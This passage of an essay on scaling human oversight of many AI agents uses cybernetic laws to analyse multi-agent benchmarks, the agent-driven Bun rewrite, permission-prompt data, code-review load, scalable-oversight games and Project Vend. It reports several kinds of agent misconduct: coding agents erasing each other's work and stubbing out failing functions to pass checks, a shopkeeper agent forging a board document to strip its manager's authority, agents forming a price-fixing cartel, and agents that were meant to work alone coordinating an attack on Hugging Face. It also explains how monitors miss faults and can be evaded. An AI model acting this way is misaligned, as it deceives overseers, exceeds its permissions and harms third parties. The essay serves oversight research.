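It also assumes that the hub catches the same share of errors however many agents it reviews. By Ashby's law, a reviewer of fixed capacity can't do that as the number of agents keeps growing. Suppose the hub has time to review only five of the ten agents properly and must approve the other five's work unchecked. The job then fails 27 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent when the hub reviews all ten. Adding a second reviewer would bring the failure rate back to 12 per cent, though someone would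 then have to coordinate the reviewers. The hub may also introduce errors into correct work. If it does so on one job in twenty, the failure rate with full review rises from 12 to 16 per cent.

Kim and colleagues tried mixed teams on the web questions, and in all three comparisons the team did better with the weaker model as the hub. Claude 3.7 Sonnet directing the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 42 per cent of the questions, while the reverse arrangement answered 37 per cent. The gap was five points for the Gemini models and two for the GPT-5 models. Differences this small could be due to chance. If they are real, they fit Beer's view that the operating units meet most of the variety and so need most of the ability to deal with it. None of the mixed teams beat a team made up entirely of the stronger model.

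### How far the results reach

In the first version, the regression explained 51 per cent of the variation in success among configurations not used to fit it. Across all six benchmarks in the revision, that fell to 37 per cent, or 41 per cent with a better measure of the models' ability. Kim and colleagues report that the regression still identifies the best arrangement for 87 per cent of the configurations they held back, but those came from benchmarks used to fit it. They concede that it predicts success rates poorly on new kinds of task.

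The correction for having only six benchmarks weakened other results as well. In the first version, coordination appeared to be especially harmful to work that involved many tools, a result that would arise less than once in a thousand times if there were no effect. After the correction, that effect was no longer significant. The term for errors spreading through work with many tools was also significant in the first version, but in the revision it was not significant even before any correction.

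Another limitation is that most of the models date from before October 2025. Kim and colleagues checked three newer ones, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, on the web questions. The regression predicted that a hybrid team would be best for all three, but it was best for none. Independent teams, which had earlier done very badly on this benchmark, beat a single agent with both Gemini models, by 11 and 6 per cent.

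The best teams of the three models scored nearly the same, between 48 and 50 per cent, but their single agents' scores varied more. A single GPT-5.2 agent scored 45 per cent, and its best team improved on that by only 7 per cent. Single agents of the two Gemini models scored 36 and 34 per cent, and their best teams improved on those scores by about 40 per cent. This agrees with the idea that a team helps most when one agent is struggling. It also means that an overseer who changes models may need to change the arrangement, and that a rule about how much autonomy to allow could go out of date within months.

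In all the benchmarks, the agents cooperated towards the same score and had no reason to mislead the orchestrator, so the errors that review caught were honest mistakes. Honest mistakes aren't arranged to escape notice, and a reviewer who compares three answers has a fair chance of spotting the one that differs. An agent with something to hide can choose what to show the reviewer and present its work so that the comparison reveals no problem. The share of errors a hub catches would then depend on what the workers are trying to do as well as on how carefully the hub checks, and we can't tell from Kim and colleagues' experiment how far that share would fall.

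## Coding agents: what people check and what they leave alone

In everyday software work, people oversee coding agents, whereas no person oversaw the agents in Kim and colleagues' experiment. The tools record approvals, interruptions and changes, so researchers can see how much people check and how much they leave to the agents.

### A million lines in eleven days

Bun is a widely used program for running and building JavaScript software. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory by hand, and he was tired of fixing the resulting leaks and crashes. In May 2026 he had AI agents translate the whole program, 535,496 lines not counting comments, into Rust, whose compiler rejects many memory-management mistakes. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how he did this in 11 days using about 50 workflows, which are loops that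 assign tasks to agents, collect reviews and apply corrections. Up to 64 copies of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, worked at once. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, so he had reason to present the work favourably, though he also lists its mistakes.

The translation added just over a million lines. At 500 lines an hour, which is fast for careful reading, one person would need about 2,000 hours, or a full working year, to read them. Sumner read a lot of the code, but he had to leave most of it to other checks.

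He made the large decisions first. The agents would translate everything at once, and as literally as possible, so that anyone who knew the old code could follow the new code. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to turn Zig patterns into Rust ones, and Claude wrote a guide from the results. He tried the procedure on three files before running the agents on all 1,448.

For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others looked for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the changes but not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case, the new code released memory that another component was still using. The compiler had accepted the code, but a reviewer caught the mistake.

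| Who or what | What it settled |
|---|---|
| Sumner | Whether to translate and how literally, the agents' rules, when to merge the result |
| Agents writing code | How to translate each file and fix each error |
| Agents reviewing code | Which changes needed correction first |
| Rust's compiler | Whether the code obeyed the language's rules, except where it was marked "unsafe" |
| Bun's test suite | Whether the program still behaved correctly in the situations the tests cover |

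The agents also got their work from the compiler and the tests. At one stage, the compiler listed about 16,000 errors, which the workflow divided among 64 agents. Bun's tests make more than a million separate checks. They are written in TypeScript, so they could run against either version of the program. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. Sumner reports that the agents did not delete or skip any tests, and before merging the code he confirmed that the tests were actually running.

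During the run, Sumner mostly dealt with exceptions, and he changed the process instead of fixing the code by hand. Two minutes after the agents started on the full set of files, some began using version-control commands that set aside or erased one another's unfinished work. Sumner banned those commands and divided the agents among four separate copies of the code, the sort of coordination Beer assigned to System Two. Later, when he asked for code that compiled, agents replaced failing functions with empty placeholders and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification. That rule applied to thousands of changes he never saw, and the problem stopped within hours.

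### What the tests missed

Sumner counts 19 known regressions (faults in things that worked before the translation) and says the team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Zig runs the contents of an assertion (a check that something is true) in every version of a program, but the Rust form the agents used is left out of the version that users get. One such assertion contained a step the program needed, so that step ran in the developers' version but not in the released one. In another case, an agent left a temporary value of 64 where the original had 2,048. This cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects needed more.

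In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Andrew Kelley (2026), who created Zig, objects to relying on the tests at all. He asks how a test suite that missed so many bugs in the old code could be enough to validate a million unreviewed lines of new code. The 19 regressions support his objection. But the tests served a narrower purpose than usual, because the agents were copying a program that already worked, and the compiler also checked for the memory faults that the tests had been missing.

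That second check also had gaps. A week after the merge, Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which AI produced, listed functions that the code wrongly treated as safe. It also proposed converting about 9,300 pieces of "unsafe" code to safe code and leaving about 4,000 unchanged.

Some evidence that the new version works comes from outside Anthropic. Prisma, a company that makes database tools, ran the same test on both versions. The old one used more and more memory until the system killed it, while the new one levelled off at about 118 megabytes. Sumner also treated merging the code and releasing it as separate steps. Anthropic put the new version into its own coding agent in June, and Willison (2026) confirmed in July that his copy contained it. The general release followed on 20 August, three months after the merge (Bun, 2026). Anyone who found a fault in the meantime could go back to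 the old version.

### Permission prompts

Sumner was an expert supervising an unusual project, so his choices may not be typical. Data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, cover a much larger group. Until August 2026, by default it asked most users for permission before each command or file change, but they could turn on automatic approval.

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and this rose to over 40 per cent by the 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

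Most turns are short, with a median of about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell a little. The increase didn't jump when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks it partly reflects growing trust and more ambitious tasks.

Anthropic interprets the figures to mean that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the agent, intervening when something goes wrong. The figures fit this interpretation, but they are averages, so they don't show that the people who approve automatically are the same ones who interrupt. Experienced users may also attempt harder work that needs more correction. And when a user doesn't interrupt, the data don't show whether they are satisfied with the work or not watching it.

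Claude Code also stops itself to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones. Complex tasks have more steps, so people do not have time to approve each one, as one would expect from Ashby's law.

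Where users did get permission prompts, they almost always agreed. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of prompts, but they reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent proposes before starting work. Information theory gives a way to compare the two. If someone rejects a share p of requests, each answer carries on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

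bits. This comes to 0.19 bits for a permission prompt and 0.96 for a plan, so an answer about a plan conveys roughly five times as much. It also affects every step that follows. The formula doesn't measure whether the answers are right, since tossing a coin would produce a full bit each time.

An approval rate of 97 per cent might only mean that nearly all the commands are harmless. To find out, Anthropic had a research vendor give coding tasks to 1,053 paid testers and, once in each session, replace the text of an ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. Testers refused six of the commands it missed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943.

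The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people may well be more careful with their own files. Anthropic also built the check and sells the product. But low stakes don't easily explain why the testers got worse during a session, because the stakes stayed the same. More prompts seem to have made each answer less careful, much like extra reports in Espejo's control dilemma.

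Anthropic had introduced the check in March 2026 and made it the default for most individual and team plans in August. A separate program looks at each action before it runs, lets routine ones through and stops those that appear dangerous. When an action is stopped, the agent has to find another way or ask the user. Anthropic said people were approving prompts out of habit, and that prompts at every step kept the agent from working on long tasks unattended. It also said many users had already given up on the prompts, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

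Data from real use provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, against 2.4 per cent of those with the automatic check. Users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

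### More changes than reviewers can read

In most companies, an agent's work has to pass a second checkpoint. The programmer submits a pull request (a proposed set of changes), and a colleague reviews it before it is added to the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened to this checkpoint at a software company whose technology chief had told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

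Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. AI accounted for only part of the rise, and the researchers' main estimate of its effect is a factor of 1.46. By the end of that period, the company was labelling about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-written. The total number of pull requests had grown by a factor of 3.1 but the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

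| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The total amount of human review increased even though its share fell. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end. If the shares apply to those totals, people commented on about 39 at the start and 65 at the end, but the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to 99. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. Reviewers' capacity for close reading hardly changed, so nearly all the additional pull requests received silent approval or automated review.

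He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, which seems fair. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, which they call essentially flat, and the share that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly.

But a steady merge rate doesn't show that the merged code was as good as before, because the company had changed who decided what to merge. Reverts are better evidence because they happen after the merge, but they reflect only the faults that somebody notices and chooses to undo. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 per cent of changes are faulty and developers revert two in five of those, giving a revert rate of 2 per cent. If the faulty share doubles to 10 per cent and developers, who now read less of the code, revert only one in five of the faulty changes, the rate is still 2 per cent. He and colleagues had no direct count of faults,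 so they couldn't tell whether something like this had happened.

They also found that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times at the levels of AI use reached by April 2026, while all pull requests grew 1.8 times. This leaves the question open, because the extra fixes could have dealt with old bugs that nobody had time to fix before, or with new ones that AI had introduced. Problems that build up slowly, such as code that nobody at the company understands, would not show up in any of these figures for some time.

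Other researchers have found limited review in open-source projects, where anyone can read the code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate was lower for those with AI, with a median gap of 8.1 points. But the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests it came from a few very active people. For contributors classed as "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30 per cent. Their rate was only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before coding agents of this kind were in use, so AI can't account for the whole difference.

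Review may also be changing in ways these counts don't capture. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of this research, cites a finding that people involved in AI-written pull requests often steer the agent instead of reviewing its code independently. Someone who steers an agent well may prevent mistakes a reviewer would otherwise have to find, but she is also less likely to question the approach she chose.

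### Supervising by exception

A person who approves each of an agent's acts can have the same information and the same power to stop it as a person who supervises by exception. But if the overseer does nothing, an agent that needs approval waits, while one supervised by exception continues until something or someone raises an alarm, as the Chilean plants would have under Beer's design. A user who accepts 97 per cent of prompts without reading them is in practice supervising by exception, with only her own attention to alert her to a problem.

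Whether supervising by exception saves effort depends on how easily somebody can find mistakes. Suppose agents make 100 changes, of which five are faulty. Reading each change beforehand takes 15 minutes, or 25 hours in all, assuming the reader catches every fault. Without a reader, each fault that reaches users takes eight hours to trace and repair. If tests catch four of the five faults and each of those takes 15 minutes to fix, supervising by exception takes nine hours. Without tests, all five faults reach users and repairing them takes 40 hours, which is 15 hours more than reading every change.

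Software is unusually well suited to the less laborious method. Anthropic points out that people can run code to see whether it works, and can test and compare results before releasing them. In law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's answer may take as much expertise as producing it. A badly drafted contract clause might cause no trouble until a dispute years later. Sumner's project was an easy case even for software, because the old program already defined the right behaviour and the tests existed before the agents started. An agent designing a new product has no such standard to meet.

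The eight-hour repair also depends on the action being reversible. In Anthropic's analysis of nearly a million actions by customers' agents, Claude classed only 0.8 per cent as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The figure is rough because it relies on Claude's classifications and some of the actions may have been simulations. If it applied to the overseer with fifty agents and 24,000 choices a day, about 192 would be irreversible. At a minute each, she could approve them all and have 288 of her 480 minutes left for exceptions among the rest.

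This division of labour is much more practical than reviewing everything, but it has two weaknesses. If nearly all of the 192 requests are sensible, she may start approving them out of habit, as the testers did. Somebody or something else also has to pick those 192 out of the 24,000, which isn't always easy even in software. For example, the commands that Sumner had to ban are routine tools for managing code and are harmless when a programmer works alone. They destroyed work only because other agents had unsaved changes in the same place.

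## AI overseers placed between people and AI workers

The person with fifty agents could have another AI system pick out the 192 irreversible actions, or she could put several AI overseers between herself and the workers. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for companies that run AI agents, takes this design from Beer's recursion principle. Each team would run a complete oversight loop for its own agents, within limits the company sets, so no central office has to watch everything.

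The framework relies on Ashby's law to argue that unaided human oversight fails "mathematically, not managerially". That seems right, but its formula is weaker than it looks:

H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O)

In the inequality H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O), H(O) is the overseer's variety, H(A) is the agents' variety, and H(A|O) is the variety the agents still show once we know what the overseer did. If the agents have 10 bits of variety and the overseer has 2, at least 8 bits remain, so the inequality holds. It holds for every overseer, however poor, so it becomes a test only when somebody decides how many bits of unregulated behaviour to accept.

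AI and other software can reduce what a person has to read. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) describes 220 runs of an agent system on the documents of 120 invented companies, where automatic monitors and fixed sorting rules left people about 2 per cent of the output to look at. One monitor found that a component was treating every document as an invoice, which explained a whole class of errors. The 2 per cent figure only measures how much output reached people, and whether it was the right output depends on the monitors.

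### Whether more levels make up for weak overseers

The Finnish social philosopher Arvid Aulin gave a general argument for adding levels. *The Law of Requisite Hierarchy* (Aulin-Ahmavaara, 1979) extended Ashby's theory and applied it to human society. As Joslyn (1993) states the law in *Law of Requisite Hierarchy*, weaker and more uncertain regulators need more hierarchy to get the same result. Aulin wrote that a lack of ability "can be compensated to a certain extent" by adding hierarchy.

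Uncertainty matters because an overseer may have the right response available and not know that it is the right one. *The Law of Requisite Knowledge*, an entry on the Principia Cybernetica website, gives Aulin's extension of Ashby's inequality:

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R) − K

H(E) is the variety of outcomes, H(D) that of the disturbances, H(R) that of the regulator's responses, and K the buffering. The new term, H(R|D), measures the regulator's uncertainty about which response suits a given disturbance. The earlier regulator had 3 bits of responses to 6 bits of disturbance and no buffering. If it always knows which response to give, the outcomes still have at least 3 bits of variety, which means at least eight different outcomes. If it chooses between two equally likely responses each time, the minimum rises to 4 bits, or sixteen outcomes.

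Aulin's law is about the result of regulation, regardless of who does the regulating. In the example of twenty units, four middle overseers took over most of what the units had been deciding, but the person at the top still settled only 20 per cent. Adding levels can improve the result without giving her more control, provided the middle overseers choose well. Aulin also expected societies to need less hierarchy as they grew richer, according to *Self-Steering and Social Hierarchy*, a later assessment of his work. Similarly, developers with better AI overseers should need fewer levels of them.

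In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), the economist Oliver Williamson modelled a firm in which each level carries out only part of what the level above intended, so the losses multiply. If each level carries out 90 per cent, about 66 per cent of the original intention is left after four levels (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). At 95 per cent per level, a firm could have eight levels with about the same total loss.

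An organization may still add levels despite this loss. Suppose every manager directs five subordinates. Adding a fifth level raises the number of workers from 625 to 3,125, and they do four and a half times as much work that matches the intentions at the top. Someone who measured only useful output would add the level. But the rest of the work also grows, from the equivalent of 215 workers to 1,280. In a firm, most of that is probably wasted effort. Among AI agents with access to live systems, some of it could do damage, in which case the total amount matters more than its percentage of all work.

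The economists Calvo and Wellisz later showed that control loss need not limit a firm's size if employees can't tell when someone is monitoring them, but may if they can. This agrees with Espejo and Gill's advice that audits should be sporadic, and it gives overseers of AI a reason to make checks look like ordinary work.

### How much an overseer should see

In 2018, years before anyone ran fifty coding agents, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed a form of stacked oversight called iterated amplification. A person with a hard question gives parts of it to several copies of a weak AI assistant and combines their answers. Developers then train a new assistant to give the combined answer directly, and the person repeats the process with copies of that one. For example, ten copies might each check one section of a long contract. The next assistant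 learns to check a whole contract alone, and ten copies of it can compare ten contracts. In each round, the person and her helpers should together know a little more than the assistant being trained, so they should be able to judge its work.

The proposal left open how much information each overseer in the chain should receive. A high-bandwidth overseer reads whole documents and long arguments, so it can use context. But some long text might persuade it to approve something terrible, and nobody can check every possible text. A low-bandwidth overseer sees only a short message at a time. If each message carries at most 20 bits, there are about a million possible messages, so developers can test the overseer's response to each one. At 200 bits there are more than 10^60 possible messages, which is too many to test.

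Ashby estimated that a letter carries 2 bits, so 20 bits is ten letters, which is very little to judge a contract by. An overseer that sees less is harder to mislead but also less capable. Dividing the work among many such overseers helps only when the parts can be understood separately. A clause on page 4 may be harmful only in combination with one on page 190, and an overseer that sees just one of them has no reason to object. Many steps that each look innocent can also add up to a harmful plan.

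Researchers have tested parts of the idea. The 2018 experiments used small algorithmic problems, with a program in place of the person. In 2021, OpenAI trained a model to summarise passages of a book, then summarise the summaries, until it had one for the whole book. The results matched human-written summaries for about 5 per cent of books, but more often they read like lists of events. Low bandwidth is probably the reason, since someone who has read only one chapter can't tell which of its events will matter at the end.

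Iterated amplification as a complete procedure did not become a standard way to train AI models, but researchers still pursue its goal. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) list it with several related methods that aim to let weaker systems oversee stronger ones. They note that most guarantees for stacking such methods had been qualitative, and try to quantify the chance of success.

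### Four games between overseers and workers

Engels and colleagues studied games in which one AI model plays an overseer and another plays a worker that tries to get past it. They measured each model's general ability by its Elo score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. On the Elo scale, which comes from chess, a gap of 400 points means the stronger side should win about ten times in eleven.

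Each model also received two Elo scores per game, one as overseer and one as worker, based on how often it won in that role. The overseer's chance of winning is then

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((worker's score − overseer's score)/400))

A model's score within a game can rise faster or slower than its general ability. It can also stop rising, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw. Engels and colleagues fitted a line relating score to general ability for each role in each game, and used these lines to estimate how well oversight would work when the worker's general ability exceeds the overseer's by 400 points.

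| Game | What the worker tries to do | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Avoid detection as the one hostile player among six | 13.5% |
| Debate | Persuade a judge that its assigned answer is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Get a hidden fault past a code reviewer | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company in a role-played story | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7 per cent is much higher than the other success rates but barely above chance, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. The figures assume that developers use the best number of oversight steps for each game, and most fall further as the gap widens.

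The trends were more encouraging in Debate and Wargames, where stronger overseers did better but stronger workers hardly improved on weak ones. In Backdoor Code, a gain in general ability helped the worker more than the reviewer. Stronger workers won more often mainly because their altered programs still worked, not because they hid faults better. Engels and colleagues conclude that designers should look for oversight tasks that favour the overseer from the start and in which extra ability helps the overseer most.

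None of the games closely resembles real work. The researchers told the workers to resist, so the results don't show how often a model would do so unprompted. Writing a story about escaping is also easier than actually escaping. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the slopes could be different for current ones. The estimates are best taken as a warning that oversight across a large gap can fail most of the time, even when everyone knows that the worker is hostile.

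### When small steps beat one large one

Engels and colleagues then asked whether intermediate overseers could help. In what they call nested scalable oversight, a trusted weak model oversees a slightly stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on up to the strongest. Every step must succeed, so the probabilities of success multiply, as in Williamson's model. But here, adding steps makes each one easier because it narrows the gap in capability between the overseer and the model it oversees.

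Suppose the strongest model is 800 points above the first overseer in general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one point in both roles. With n steps, each step covers 800/n points. If an overseer has a built-in advantage of a points over a worker of equal general ability, the chance that all n steps succeed is

(1 / (1 + 10^((800/n − a)/400)))^n

The following figures apply this formula to two invented games.

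| Steps | Overseer has a 400-point advantage | No advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 27% | 0.03% |

With the advantage, going from one step to four raises the chance of success from 9 to 33 per cent, but eight steps are worse than four because there are more chances to fail. Without the advantage, every extra step lowers the chance of success, and Engels and colleagues prove that one step is best in that case, for equal slopes. So Aulin was right that hierarchy helps "to a certain extent", but in this model more levels of AI overseers can help only when checking is easier than evading the check.

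The calculation treats the steps as independent, and the researchers never tested a chain of several steps. In practice, a model that evades its overseer would go on to oversee the next model, and might help that one evade oversight too. Developers also have to repeat the process with each new generation of models, and Engels and colleagues suggest thinking of control as having a half-life. If each repetition carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control permanently, the chance of still having control is below half after seven repetitions.

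### An AI manager for an AI shopkeeper

Project Vend tested a small hierarchy with real customers. In the first phase, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7, named Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Its instructions, which Willison quotes, were to make a profit from popular products and not to let its balance fall below zero. It lost money, partly because employees persuaded it to give them discounts and free items.

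Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the company gave Claudius newer models and better tools, and put a second agent, Seymour Cash, in charge of it. Anthropic hoped Cash would end the careless discounts and giveaways. Cash could set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius had to report to it over a chat channel. Cash announced that it must approve all financial decisions and that nothing should sell at a margin under 50 per cent.

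By those targets, the manager worked. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half. Cash refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up the whole price instead of part of it. The generosity had shifted to refunds and credits, which nobody had asked Cash to cut. Anthropic doesn't give the sums involved, but thinks the shop may have become profitable in spite of Cash.

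Some mornings, staff found that the two agents had chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to sign until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures. The second level of approval didn't help, because the overseeing agent didn't know about the law either.

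Anthropic found procedures more useful than the manager. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius now had to look up prices and delivery times before answering. It quoted higher prices and longer waits as a result, but both were more realistic. The inventory system always showed what each item had cost, which made it harder to sell at a loss by accident. Claudius could also collect payment before placing an order.

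These procedures worked better, I would expect, for reasons that Aulin's inequality makes plain.

A price list reduces Claudius's uncertainty about what to charge because it supplies outside information. Cash, the manager, could add little such information. Most of what it had came from Claudius, and it ran on the same underlying model, so it shared many of Claudius's blind spots. Clothius, a third agent that designed custom merchandise, was more successful than Cash. Anthropic attributes this to the clear separation of roles, which left Claudius to sell food and drinks.

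The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, since Anthropic made many of them at about the same time. The models improved, and employees grew tired of pestering Claudius for deals. People also kept control of the most important step, payment, which Claudius could make only through a human.

### Later shops

In December 2025, reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* tested the shopkeeper and its manager in their newsroom. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the business started with $1,000 and ended in financial ruin after buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. By the newspaper's account, the shopkeeper passed its manager a forged document in which the board suspended the manager's powers. The two agents discussed it, and the manager gave in. The manager lacked the kind of independent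 check that Beer's Three Star provides, because it had no way to ask the board directly.

Newer models run simulated shops much better than older ones. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000 on average across five runs. When it competed with other AI shopkeepers, it organised a price-fixing cartel and steered rivals towards expensive suppliers. A manager that checked only profit would have found no problem, so a more capable worker can need a broader check than a less capable one.

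Andon Labs has moved on to full-sized businesses. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes a San Francisco shop where an agent running on Claude received $100,000, a company credit card and authority over two human employees. According to Fortune (2026), each of the company's shops and cafés has a lead agent acting as chief executive, with sub-agents for purchasing, customer messages and logistics. Co-founder Lukas Petersson told the magazine that the businesses operate without any human decision-maker. But the founders have written that they monitor every interaction, so people still oversee the lead agent, even if they seldom intervene.

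There is little independent evidence of how well this works. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a report that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. New shops with human managers often lose money too, and nobody has published a comparison with the same shop run by a single agent.

### Overseers that make the same mistakes

Claudius and its manager are an example of correlated error, in which two systems tend to go wrong on the same cases. Suppose a worker and an overseer each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly. If their mistakes are independent, the overseer correctly answers nine of the ten questions that the worker gets wrong. If they share six of their mistakes, it correctly answers only four, which makes it less than half as useful as a check even though its accuracy is still 90 per cent.

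Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this overlap. They built on a score that compares how often two models are right or wrong together with how often independent models of the same accuracy would be:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In the example, independent models would be right together on 81 questions and wrong together on one, so their expected agreement is 82 per cent. Sharing six mistakes raises the observed agreement to 92 per cent, so k is 0.10/0.18, or 0.56. The researchers' own measure also accounts for which wrong answers the models give and how confident they are.

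They then had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without access to the correct ones. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The evidence is correlational and comes from questions with fixed answers, so it may not fully apply to long tasks.

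Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found much the same in a larger collection of models. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, and between more accurate models. When one model judged others, it overrated weaker models because it accepted mistakes it would have made too. It underrated stronger ones because it couldn't recognise right answers to questions it would have got wrong. An AI overseer weaker than its workers could therefore obstruct good work while letting shared errors through.

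Adding overseers also helps less when they tend to miss the same faults. Suppose each overseer misses 10 per cent of faults. If their misses were independent, three overseers would all miss only one fault in a thousand. But if the overseers are copies of one model that never notices 5 per cent of faults, three or thirty of them would still miss about 5 per cent.

Buying the overseer from a different company may be less of a remedy than it seems. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting companies or model families can overstate how diverse a system is, and recommends measuring how the models actually behave. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) adds that even a different model has nothing to compare the work with unless someone has written down what the work should do. A reviewer that sees only code can find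 contradictions in the code, but it can't find a requirement that the programmer never mentioned. The price checks in Project Vend and the old version of Bun both provided an outside standard to compare the work with.

Similarity to the model it watches can also help an overseer. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes an observer trained to predict the behaviour of the model Qwen3.6-27B. The observer did better than existing methods on five oversight tasks, and part of its advantage over outside monitors came from sharing the watched model's weights, the numbers set during training. This could be compatible with the findings on correlated error, since a copy may be good at recognising what the other model is doing but bad at noticing mistakes they both make.

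AI overseers can improve results despite these problems. *ReplayRCA* (2026) replayed AI workers' tasks to estimate the effect of an AI supervisor stepping in partway through. After a deduction for interrupting work that would have succeeded anyway, the two best of the five supervisors gained 29.1 and 27.5 points. They were fairly small models, but they wrote the most reasoning at each checkpoint, about 5,900 and 8,700 tokens, compared with about 1,000 for GPT-6.1 Sol. More reasoning per decision may therefore matter more than a stronger model, though five supervisors are too few to be sure.

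A person at the top can measure her AI overseer in a similar way, by planting faults in the work and counting how many it reports. If it catches all of 30 planted faults, she can be about 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than one in ten faults of that kind. Reading 30 results takes her perhaps half an hour, far less than reviewing the agents' work herself. The overseer must not be able to tell planted faults from real ones, or it could be careful only with the planted ones. The test also covers only the kinds of fault she thinks to plant.

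## The OpenAI agents that organised themselves in July 2026

Anthropic chose to put a manager above its AI shopkeeper. In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of AI agents on a test of hacking skills and gave them no manager, because each was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. They shared out work, made rules for doing it, and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

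*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an organisation that no person designed. For the investigation, two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records.

### A test for agents working alone

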